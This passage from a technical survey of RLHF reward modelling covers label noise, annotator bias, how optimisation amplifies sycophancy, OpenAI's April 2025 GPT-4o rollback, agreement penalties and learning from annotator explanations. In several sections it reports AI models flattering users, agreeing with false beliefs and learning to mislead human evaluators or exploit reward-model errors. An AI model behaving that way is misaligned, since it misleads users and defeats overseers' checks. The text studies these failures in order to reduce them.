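In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap by the size of each comparison's margin. Swapping labels on the "hard" comparisons, which had the smallest margins, almost destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while swapping them on the "easy" ones, which had the largest, left most of it intact. DeBERTa's predicted preference changed on 40% of test comparisons after the hard swap and on 23% after the easy swap. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous comparisons are especially harmful.

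This result is the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model suggests. Reversing a comparison with a margin of 0.2 lowers the probability of the recorded label only from 0.55 to 0.45, a weak false signal, while reversing one with a margin of 3 lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05. Wu does not say which model's margins were used to sort the comparisons, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. The finding needs replication before developers base decisions about annotation on it.

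#### Choosing the best of several outputs

Wu then tested whether a corrupted reward model selects worse outputs. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and a reward model trained on the unswapped labels scored the selected responses.

With a reward model trained on clean labels, selection raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% selection was effectively no better than picking at random. Each reward model's score for the selected response still rose with the number of responses to choose from. The highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two even if the scores are random, so this rise isn't evidence that the selected responses got better.

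The clean model, used as the grader, was also trained on the original labels. If HH-RLHF annotators shared a systematic error, the clean model learned it and scored outputs that reflected it more highly. The test therefore measures how far selection departs from the clean model's ranking of outputs, which may differ from what people would want on reflection.

Wu's swaps help estimate the harm from random error, but not from a shared bias such as the agreement bonus. Other methods did detect the corruption. A statistical comparison of several training runs detected it even at a 10% swap rate, but this requires a reference model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers normally don't have.

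### How wrong can the model of the annotator be?

The Bradley-Terry model simplifies how people choose. Developers could tolerate small inaccuracies in it if these caused only small errors in the reward. Most theory on whether they do concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from a person's actions instead of from comparisons, so the results are only a guide for comparisons.

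In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that, in a task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions could come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one it infers. In the proof, this person departs from the assumed behaviour only at the recorded actions. The departure covers such a narrow range that her behaviour as a whole barely differs from what the program assumes, but all the data comes from that range.

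Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases can't become attractive again as it increases further. Then the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2 / c) × (the average difference between the person's real and assumed behaviour),

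where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the researchers measure the difference as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Under this condition, making the model of the person more accurate tightens the limit on the error.

Researchers tested how assumptions about human behaviour affect reward inference by having ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's location under different assumptions about how they played, ranging from nearly perfectly to like the imitation policy. The inferred location was more accurate when the assumption was closer to how people really played.

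Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how error is measured in that work, because a tiny reward and its opposite are numerically close but rank policies in opposite order. They also object that the hopeful result assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and relies on a condition whose realism is unclear. Using a distance that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies the same way, they find that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error under the standard models of a noisily rational person.

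A slight bias can reverse the inferred ranking of two nearly equal outputs. A margin of 0.02 produces a choice probability of 0.505 and a margin of −0.02 produces 0.495, so a shift of one percentage point is enough. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, and Skalse and Abate would count it as a large one. Neither result establishes how often real biases fall in the damaging direction.

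Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a criterion that helps to sort harmful inaccuracies from harmless ones when data is unlimited. A wrong assumption is harmless if the person behaves as the assumption would predict for some other reward that ranks everything in the same order as their true reward.

Assuming the wrong value of the rationality parameter k does not change the learned ranking of outputs. An annotator with k = 0.5 chooses exactly as one with k = 1 would if all rewards were half as large, and halving all rewards preserves their order. An annotator biased by the agreement bonus chooses exactly as an unbiased one would if agreement were really worth 1.5, and that reward ranks some outputs differently. Developers can therefore be badly wrong about how noisy annotators are and still learn the right ranking, provided the noise is the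 same everywhere and unbiased.

### When a reward model improves on its labels

A learner does not necessarily copy all its supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong language models on labels written by weaker ones, and the strong models outperformed their supervisors. This is expected when the errors are random. If random errors reverse 20% of labels, a learner that fits the label frequencies correctly will still favour the better output in every pair.

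A systematic error is different because it can be predicted from the outputs. When annotators favour outputs that agree with the user, any learner that can recognise agreement can lower its loss by reproducing that preference. A more capable learner may do this better. It might still avoid learning the error if it has already learned the intended task well and the faulty labels are too few or too inconsistent to override that learning.

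Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite the result by Burns and colleagues as grounds for optimism, but standard training failed in their own experiments. They used questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and an answer that a biased person would choose. When simulated annotators picked the biased answer three times out of four, standard training reduced the language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%. Although a quarter of the labels were right, the trained policy almost always followed the majority.

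When biased and correct labels were equally common, standard training left the policy at 47.9%, close to where it started. The formula predicts this result, because training on labels that are wrong half the time produces no preference either way. When more than half are wrong, training produces the wrong preference.

### Correcting the loss for random errors

If developers know the rate of random error, they can allow for it in training. The simplest way is to replace the predicted probability in the loss with the one derived at the start of this section:

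loss = −log(e + (1 − 2e)·σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

With unlimited data and the right e, the learned margin in the earlier example returns from 0.99 to 2. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with e = 0.05 because half of those random answers are right by chance.

Another version keeps the original loss but subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

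corrected loss = ((1 − e)·loss(recorded label) − e·loss(opposite label)) / (1 − 2e).

If annotators record the wrong label at random with probability e = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the usual loss for the recorded label, minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over these random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true labels would have given.

Wu lists several noise-robust methods, including ones that let the error rate vary between comparisons, and argues that all of them rely on an identifiable pattern of errors. A correction for random slips can do harm when annotators share a bias. In the example with the agreement bonus, annotators choose the better output 38% of the time. If a developer wrongly attributes this to 20% random slips, the correction moves the margin further in the wrong direction, from −0.5 to −0.87, because the formula assumes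 that the majority is right and that the slips made its preference look weaker than it is.

Reward models also tolerate random error better than other kinds. Wu cites earlier work in which they withstood random flips in up to 30–40% of labels. A noise-robust loss can restore the size of the margins and make better use of limited data, but it can't distinguish a mistake many annotators share from a genuine preference.

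### Trusting some choices less than others

Horter and colleagues try to reduce the influence of biased choices by giving every comparison its own rationality parameter, k. Earlier methods varied k by annotator or by question difficulty. But varying it by difficulty discounts every answer to a difficult question, including any good ones, so they base k on the choice itself.

The method has three steps:

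1. A language model reads the prompt, both outputs and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula converts D into the rationality parameter: k = σ(s·(t − D)). Here t is the threshold at which trust falls to one half, and s sets how sharply it falls. The researchers choose both values using validation data.
3. The reward model trains on the comparison with probability σ(k·(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), so a choice with k near 0 has little effect.

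The method works by giving some choices a higher k than others, because lowering k for every comparison would only rescale the rewards. In the agreement example, suppose the judge assigns k = 0.9 to votes for the correction and k = 0.1 to votes for the agreeable answer. The learned margin changes from −0.5 to about +2.4. The sign is now correct, but the margin is well above its true value of 1 because the judge has almost entirely discounted the votes for the agreeable answer.

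The researchers tested the method with Mistral-7B as the policy on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The table shows the share of test questions the policy answered correctly.

| Biased labels per correct label | Standard training, k = 1 | Separate k for each comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other values of k, whether fixed or random, did no better than k = 1 at the 3:1 ratio. On a second, much smaller set of questions, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for standard training. It also worked with another language model, Qwen3-8B, whose score on CogBias rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, barely changed.

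These gains depend on the judge's accuracy. For CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those types. With this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. For the 21 biases where its accuracy exceeded 85%, the method improved the policy by more than 80 percentage points over standard training. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was 1 point or less.

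Since every pair contained one correct answer and one biased answer, a judge that recognised the biased answer also knew the correct one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's knowledge, and little from the annotators. Training a reward model directly on the judge's choices would test this, but the reported baselines only vary k. The annotators were also simulated, and real preference data rarely comes with a known correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They defend it for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. It is unclear whether the same defence applies to warmth or agreement, where an annotator may really prefer the answer she chose.

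### Checking for a bias that annotators share

Researchers can also look for traces of a suspected bias in finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such an audit to test their hypothesis that strained annotators favour immediate emotional validation. The audit examines what language models write, because held-out comparisons from the same annotators can't reveal this bias.

The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral factual matters and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Every model answers each prompt at least five times. The auditors measure features such as how many sentences validate the user's feelings, how many redirect the user towards advice or help, and how early the first validating sentence appears.

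If strained annotators shaped the reward, the researchers expect the model to validate users strongly and delay advice mainly when prompts are distressing. They assume that training for general warmth would instead affect all kinds of prompts about equally. However, the predicted pattern could have other causes, such as a developer's deliberate choice to comfort distressed users.

The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented language model. The stages share a base model, which makes changes between them easier to interpret. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons. The pilot can therefore test whether a style of response spreads from a model judge to the model trained on its ratings, but not whether strain on human annotators caused that style.

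For that, researchers would need to know whether individual annotators increasingly prefer validation as they see more distressing material. Annotation companies may have the records, but outsiders don't have access to them. Researchers could also compare annotators' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, but the experiment would need safeguards against harming the annotators.

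## How optimising the reward model enlarges an error

In the agreement example, annotators chose the answer that agreed with the user in 62% of comparisons, and the reward model scored it 0.5 higher than the better answer, which corrected the user. A policy trained hard to maximise this reward can agree with the user in 90% or more of its answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases a bias like this and when it doesn't.

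### How training reweights the starting policy

Developers usually want a policy that scores well but stays close to the one they started with. For each prompt, training therefore tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved. The optimisation pressure β sets the price of moving, and a large β makes it cheap. One policy maximises this expression exactly:

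new probability of an output = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy with these probabilities maximises the expression above because, for any policy, the expression equals a constant minus 1/β times that policy's KL divergence from this one, and the divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

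Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. At β = 2, agreeing answers have a weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and correcting answers have a weight of 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90. The new policy agrees with probability 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90) ≈ 54%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same training with the true reward, which is 1 higher for correcting than for agreeing.

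| Optimisation pressure β | Agreement, learned reward | Agreement, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (starting policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 14% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 6 | 90% | 0.1% |

More optimisation pressure makes the false agreement the usual answer under the learned reward, though the same pressure would have nearly eliminated it under the true reward.

A reward gap of d multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × d), so a small bias can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to annotators working under strain. In their example, a reward gap of 0.12 would double the odds of the favoured answer at β = 6 and more than triple them at β = 10.

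The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Random labelling errors shrink the differences between rewards, so they act roughly like a lower β. A developer who raises β to compensate also strengthens the effect of any systematic error in the rewards.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any measurable property of an output, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If g is the property,

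change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's outputs, and it is positive when outputs with more of the property tend to have a higher exp(β × reward). It appears because, under the reweighting formula, the new average of g is the starting policy's average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z.

The theorem applies even if the property isn't the reason for the high reward. If a reward model gives higher rewards to cheerful answers, and answers that agree with the user tend to be more cheerful, training increases agreement along with cheerfulness.

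For a property that an output either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting outputs. In the example at β = 2, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, which accounts for the rise from 30% to 54%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected from amplification. The next table shows the effect of the same reward gap of 0.5 at different starting rates.

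| Starting rate of agreement | At β = 2 | At β = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |

This protection weakens as pressure rises. At β = 6, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 20 whatever the starting rate, and a rate that started at 0.1% would pass 50% at about β = 14. Actual training might not get that far, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the policy produces during training, and a very rare answer may never come up.

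### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change simplifies to

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

In the example, this predicts a rise of 5.3 percentage points at β = 0.5 and 21 points at β = 2, while the exact figures are 5.5 and 24. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. They prove that if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across prompts, training increases agreement over some range of small β. The theorem doesn't give the width of that range.

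At higher pressure the average reward can be misleading, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring outputs. A counterexample in the paper's appendix shows this, and swapping its two kinds of answer, as here, makes it more worrying. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1%, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 3. The average reward strongly favours correction. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 16% at β = 1, but is 23% at β = 2 and 64% at β = 3, as the persuasive answers gain weight. A developer who tested this reward model only at low pressure would conclude that it reduced sycophancy.

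### Selecting the best of N outputs

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. An output wins if none of the other N − 1 candidates scores higher. Let U be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. The chance that this output beats the others is then U^(N − 1), and

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)).

Apart from ties, this formula is exact, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates the exponential one.

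Suppose small differences break the ties in the example, but every agreeing answer still outscores every correcting one. The selected answer then agrees with the user unless all N candidates correct him, so the rate of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N. This rate rises from 30% with one candidate to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight. If the starting rate were 1%, it would reach 47% with 64 candidates.

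Only the order of the scores matters in this example. If agreeing answers always score higher than the others, a gap of 0.01 does as much damage as a gap of 0.5, so random errors that shrink all the margins don't reduce the damage. In real reward models, the two groups' scores overlap, so agreement grows more slowly than it does here.

### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a reward gap that already exists. To find where the gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They compute the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly and data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap. In the running example, both are log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5.

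The statistic averages log-odds, so it can have the opposite sign from the majority of votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower because the fawning answers' log-odds are so negative.

That negative gap predicts that agreement will fall under weak pressure, but here the prediction holds only for β below about 0.1. At β = 1 the policy has already replaced the fawning answers with ordinary agreeable ones, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. Developers can easily calculate the mean gap, but its sign alone doesn't reliably predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

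Real annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a further theorem allows for some mismatch. Let B be the annotators' average log-odds on mixed pairs and ε the average difference between their real choice probabilities and the reward model's predictions. If all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average mismatch of 2 percentage points, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.28. A mismatch of 5 points removes the guarantee. The paper constructs an example of the reversal using four answers with inconsistent preferences between them, for which B is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.066.

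Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the misconception and prefer the answer they think is true. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and they conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic policies. They haven't tested this, but it fits the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions. However, Chatbot Arena differs from other sources of comparisons in many other ways.

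### Tests on existing reward models

The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so agreement learned on one prompt can carry over to another. Training can also exploit reward model errors that don't come from the annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a policy's score from the reward model kept rising after its score from a larger reference model had begun to fall.

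Shapira and colleagues therefore measured the reward gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's mistaken view. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure. In others, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

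On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less prone to the problem. On the other 60–70% of prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward. The total effect of training depends on the size of these reward gaps and how often the starting policy already agrees.

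The instructions may have changed more than agreement with the user. An answer written to support the user may also sound more encouraging or hedge less, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. In one of the three randomly chosen prompts shown in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

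In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether the average reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. A result like this was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the experiment does show that a gap measured on answers one model wrote to instructions carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

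The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it was more sycophantic afterwards. This agrees with the theory, but they compared only one pair of models, and other changes during training could have contributed.

None of these experiments measured the annotators' own preference for agreement on the test prompts. The reward gap may come from annotators who favoured agreement, as the theorems describe, or from a reward model that learned a spurious feature from sound judgements, as in the example of the red and blue boxes. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a property of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, and count this in favour of feedback based on explicit rules or on supervision by other models. Their theorems support that reading under ideal conditions, but the experiments can't distinguish the two causes.

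### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 is a public example of sycophancy that grew during training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

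The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

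An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 1 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correction leads by 0.2, and training at β = 6 would lower a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 11%. If the main reward has only 60%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1, and the same training would raise the rate from 30% to 44%.

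OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to confirm this explanation for GPT-4o. It calls its account an "early assessment" and says that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have contributed in combination. The two posts don't give the weights of the signals, compare versions of the model trained with and without the user ratings, or show how often users rewarded agreement with something false rather than a friendly tone. The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe plausibly explains the episode, but the episode is only weak evidence for it.

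OpenAI is more definite about how the update passed its checks. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on that result.

Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that went into the new reward signal. If users overrate agreement, training on their ratings pushes the model towards it, and users then rate the resulting model favourably in the trial. Asking other people to judge correctness may not solve the problem, because Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

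Withdrawing the update did not end sycophancy in language models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reward models.

### A penalty for agreement

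If developers know that a reward model favours agreement, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They require the new policy to agree with a false belief no more often than the starting policy did. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one, and developers can reach it by training as usual with

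corrected reward = reward − λ, for answers that agree with a false belief,

where

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the running example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is exp(0.5β), so λ = 0.5 at every pressure. Agreeing and correcting answers then both have a reward of 0.5, and the policy still agrees 30% of the time after training. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds that ordinary training would give answers of the same kind, so the policy keeps what it learned about other qualities.

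When rewards vary within each group, the penalty λ depends on the pressure β. With the few very persuasive answers described earlier, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but a λ of about 0.47 is needed at β = 3. A developer who changes β therefore has to recalculate λ.

This penalty stops the error from growing but doesn't undo it. The annotators' bonus for agreement was 1.5, and a penalty of 0.5 removes only enough of it to give the two answers equal rewards. Subtracting the full 1.5 would restore the true reward and bring agreement down to 5% at β = 2. Choosing that larger penalty requires knowing how much the annotators overrate agreement, which their comparisons alone do not show.

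Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although the rate may still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test either version, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It remains to be shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

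Every version must detect both agreement and false beliefs. A language model could judge whether an answer agrees with the user, or developers could look for signs of agreement in the policy's internal activity. Either detector will make mistakes, since people often imply a belief without stating it, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from mild support. A policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If developers penalise agreement without checking whether the belief is false, they also discourage the policy from confirming users' correct beliefs.

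Even a perfect detector of agreement with stated beliefs would miss other kinds of flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT* that a model can affirm a user's self-image or unstated assumptions without endorsing any claim that can be checked against the facts. An annotator preference for a confident tone would need its own detector and penalty, and an error nobody has thought to look for would get no penalty.

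## Explanations that name features or mark passages

The annotator's choice of the large red box over the small blue one does not show whether the reward should depend on size or colour. If she adds that she chose it for its size, a developer learns that a difference in size should change the reward, and may also conclude that a difference in colour should not. This second conclusion is an invariance constraint, a rule that some difference must leave the reward unchanged. Here it rules out the weights (0, 2) and (1, 1) and leaves (2, 0). More comparisons of the same kind could not rule them out.

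### Earlier work on classifiers

Learning from annotators' explanations predates modern reward models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the evidence for each label they gave a text, so that a program could learn from fewer texts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used expert annotations to correct classifiers that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. They penalised selected input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. The resulting models did much better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

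For the boxes, the input gradients of the reward are the weights a and c. A penalty on c alone selects (2, 0), while the usual penalty on both weights selected (1, 1).

### Asking which feature mattered most

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) brought feature explanations to reward learning in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. To learn how a person wants a self-driving car to behave, they showed her two short drives, asked which she preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars.

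If θ_f is the weight of feature f, the program assumes that

P(she names f) = exp(k · θ_f · |difference in f|) / (sum of the same expression over all features).

She is therefore likely to name a feature that matters to her and differs a lot between the two drives. The rationality parameter k can have one value for choices and another for naming features.

With the boxes, both features differ by 1, so the chance that she names size is σ(k · (a − c)). Her answer therefore depends only on a − c, which her choice between the boxes did not determine. At k = 1, this chance equals the chance that she would prefer a large blue box to a small red one, so under this model naming a feature gives the same information about a − c as making that comparison.

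Asking annotators which feature mattered most doesn't impose an invariance constraint, because a feature they don't name can still matter. An annotator with weights of 1.5 on size and 0.5 on colour cares about colour but would still name size 73% of the time.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the program learned more accurate rewards from the same number of questions when it also asked about features. This remained true when the simulated people made mistakes at rates estimated from a pilot study. Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. The program fitted one reward to each set of answers, and the students compared the resulting drives in ten new situations. They chose the drive produced by the reward fitted to the feature answers 74% of the time.

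The feature answers may not explain all of the improvement. The study matched the number of questions, but a two-part question requires more work from the annotator. The program also selected different drives when it planned to ask about features, favouring pairs that differed in only a few features. In the pilot, people's estimated k for choosing between drives was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. Basu and colleagues suggest that the pairs shown with feature questions may have been easier to compare.

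They also tested an "I don't know" option, which let people skip the feature question when several features contributed about equally. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability the program gave those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The probability fell to 0.003 when the program also accounted for skipping as it selected questions. The researchers had expected a better model of the annotator to help, and they suspect that it interacted badly with their rule for selecting questions.

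### Learning from what the annotator leaves out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use the features that an annotator doesn't mention. In their main example, a person teaches a program which mushrooms to pick. If she says she prefers one mushroom for its colour and shape, they infer that its weight doesn't matter to her. Linguists call inferences from what a cooperative speaker leaves unsaid "pragmatic".

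The method has two parts. In addition to asking which mushroom is better, it asks about features separately, for instance whether she prefers the colour of mushroom A or of mushroom B. Training then minimises

loss = (1 − w) × comparison loss + w × feature loss.

The comparison loss is the usual one, and the feature loss applies the same formula to each feature j and adds up the results:

feature loss = −Σ log σ(r_j(preferred value) − r_j(other value)).

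The mixing weight w lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 worked best. The feature loss requires the reward to be a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. The annotator's answers show which colour or shape she prefers, but not how much colour should matter relative to shape.

The second part adds comparisons that the annotator never made:

1. The annotator describes the features that decided her choice.
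2. The program lists the features that she didn't mention.
3. For every combination of the unmentioned features, the program copies the comparison and exchanges the two outputs' values for those features.
4. It gives each copy the original label and adds it to the training data.

Suppose that an output with feature values ⟨0, 1⟩ beats one with ⟨10, 2⟩ and the annotator mentions only the first feature. The program swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison in which ⟨0, 2⟩ beats ⟨10, 1⟩. If m unmentioned features differ, it can add 2^m − 1 comparisons. For two mushrooms that differ in all six features, an explanation that names one feature yields 31.

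When a swap changes one feature and leaves the others unchanged, the new comparison is a counterfactual pair. In the box example, the annotator prefers the large red box to the small blue one and gives size as her reason. Swapping the colours produces a pair in which the large blue box is preferred to the small red one.

| Weights (a, c) | Loss on the original pair | Loss on the swapped pair | Total |
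| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 |

The three sets of weights now have different losses, and training removes the weight on colour. At each step, the original pair raises c in proportion to σ(−(a + c)) and the swapped pair lowers it in proportion to σ(−(a − c)). If c is positive, the swapped pair has the smaller margin and therefore the larger effect, so c falls to zero.

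The swap can even correct the annotator who mistakes red boxes for large ones. She also gives size as her reason, so the program adds a pair in which a large blue box beats a small red one. She would have chosen the red box, but the blue one is right for someone who wants room for toys. The correction works only because the red box in the recorded pair really was larger. If she had picked a small red box over a large blue one because the red one looked bigger to her, the same swap would teach the reward model to prefer small boxes.

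### Mushrooms, flights and a user study

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated mushrooms that had six features, such as smell and texture, each with three possible values. A program labelled the comparisons and named the relevant features without error. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons alone, one on comparisons and feature questions, one on comparisons and swaps, and one on all three. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the truly best mushroom.

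Learning from comparisons alone did worst, and the full method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. This is expected, because having fewer relevant features leaves more irrelevant ones to swap.

The second task used real descriptions of flight preferences from an existing dataset, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 read each description and listed which of eight features mattered. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again needed fewer comparisons than standard training to learn an accurate reward.

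Finally, 36 people judged mushrooms by answering 30 questions each, with 12 people assigned to each type of question. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. The researchers also compared the effort involved with that of making plain comparisons.

| Compared with plain comparisons | Feature questions | Feature questions and descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder to describe preferences | yes (p = 0.02) | no significant difference (p = 0.43) |
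| More frustrating | yes (p = 0.01) | no significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | yes (p = 0.03) | no significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Only the group without descriptions reported extra effort, which is odd because the other group, according to the study, answered feature questions and also wrote descriptions. With 12 people in each group, differences between the people could explain this. A non-significant result in so small a group also doesn't show that writing descriptions takes no extra effort.

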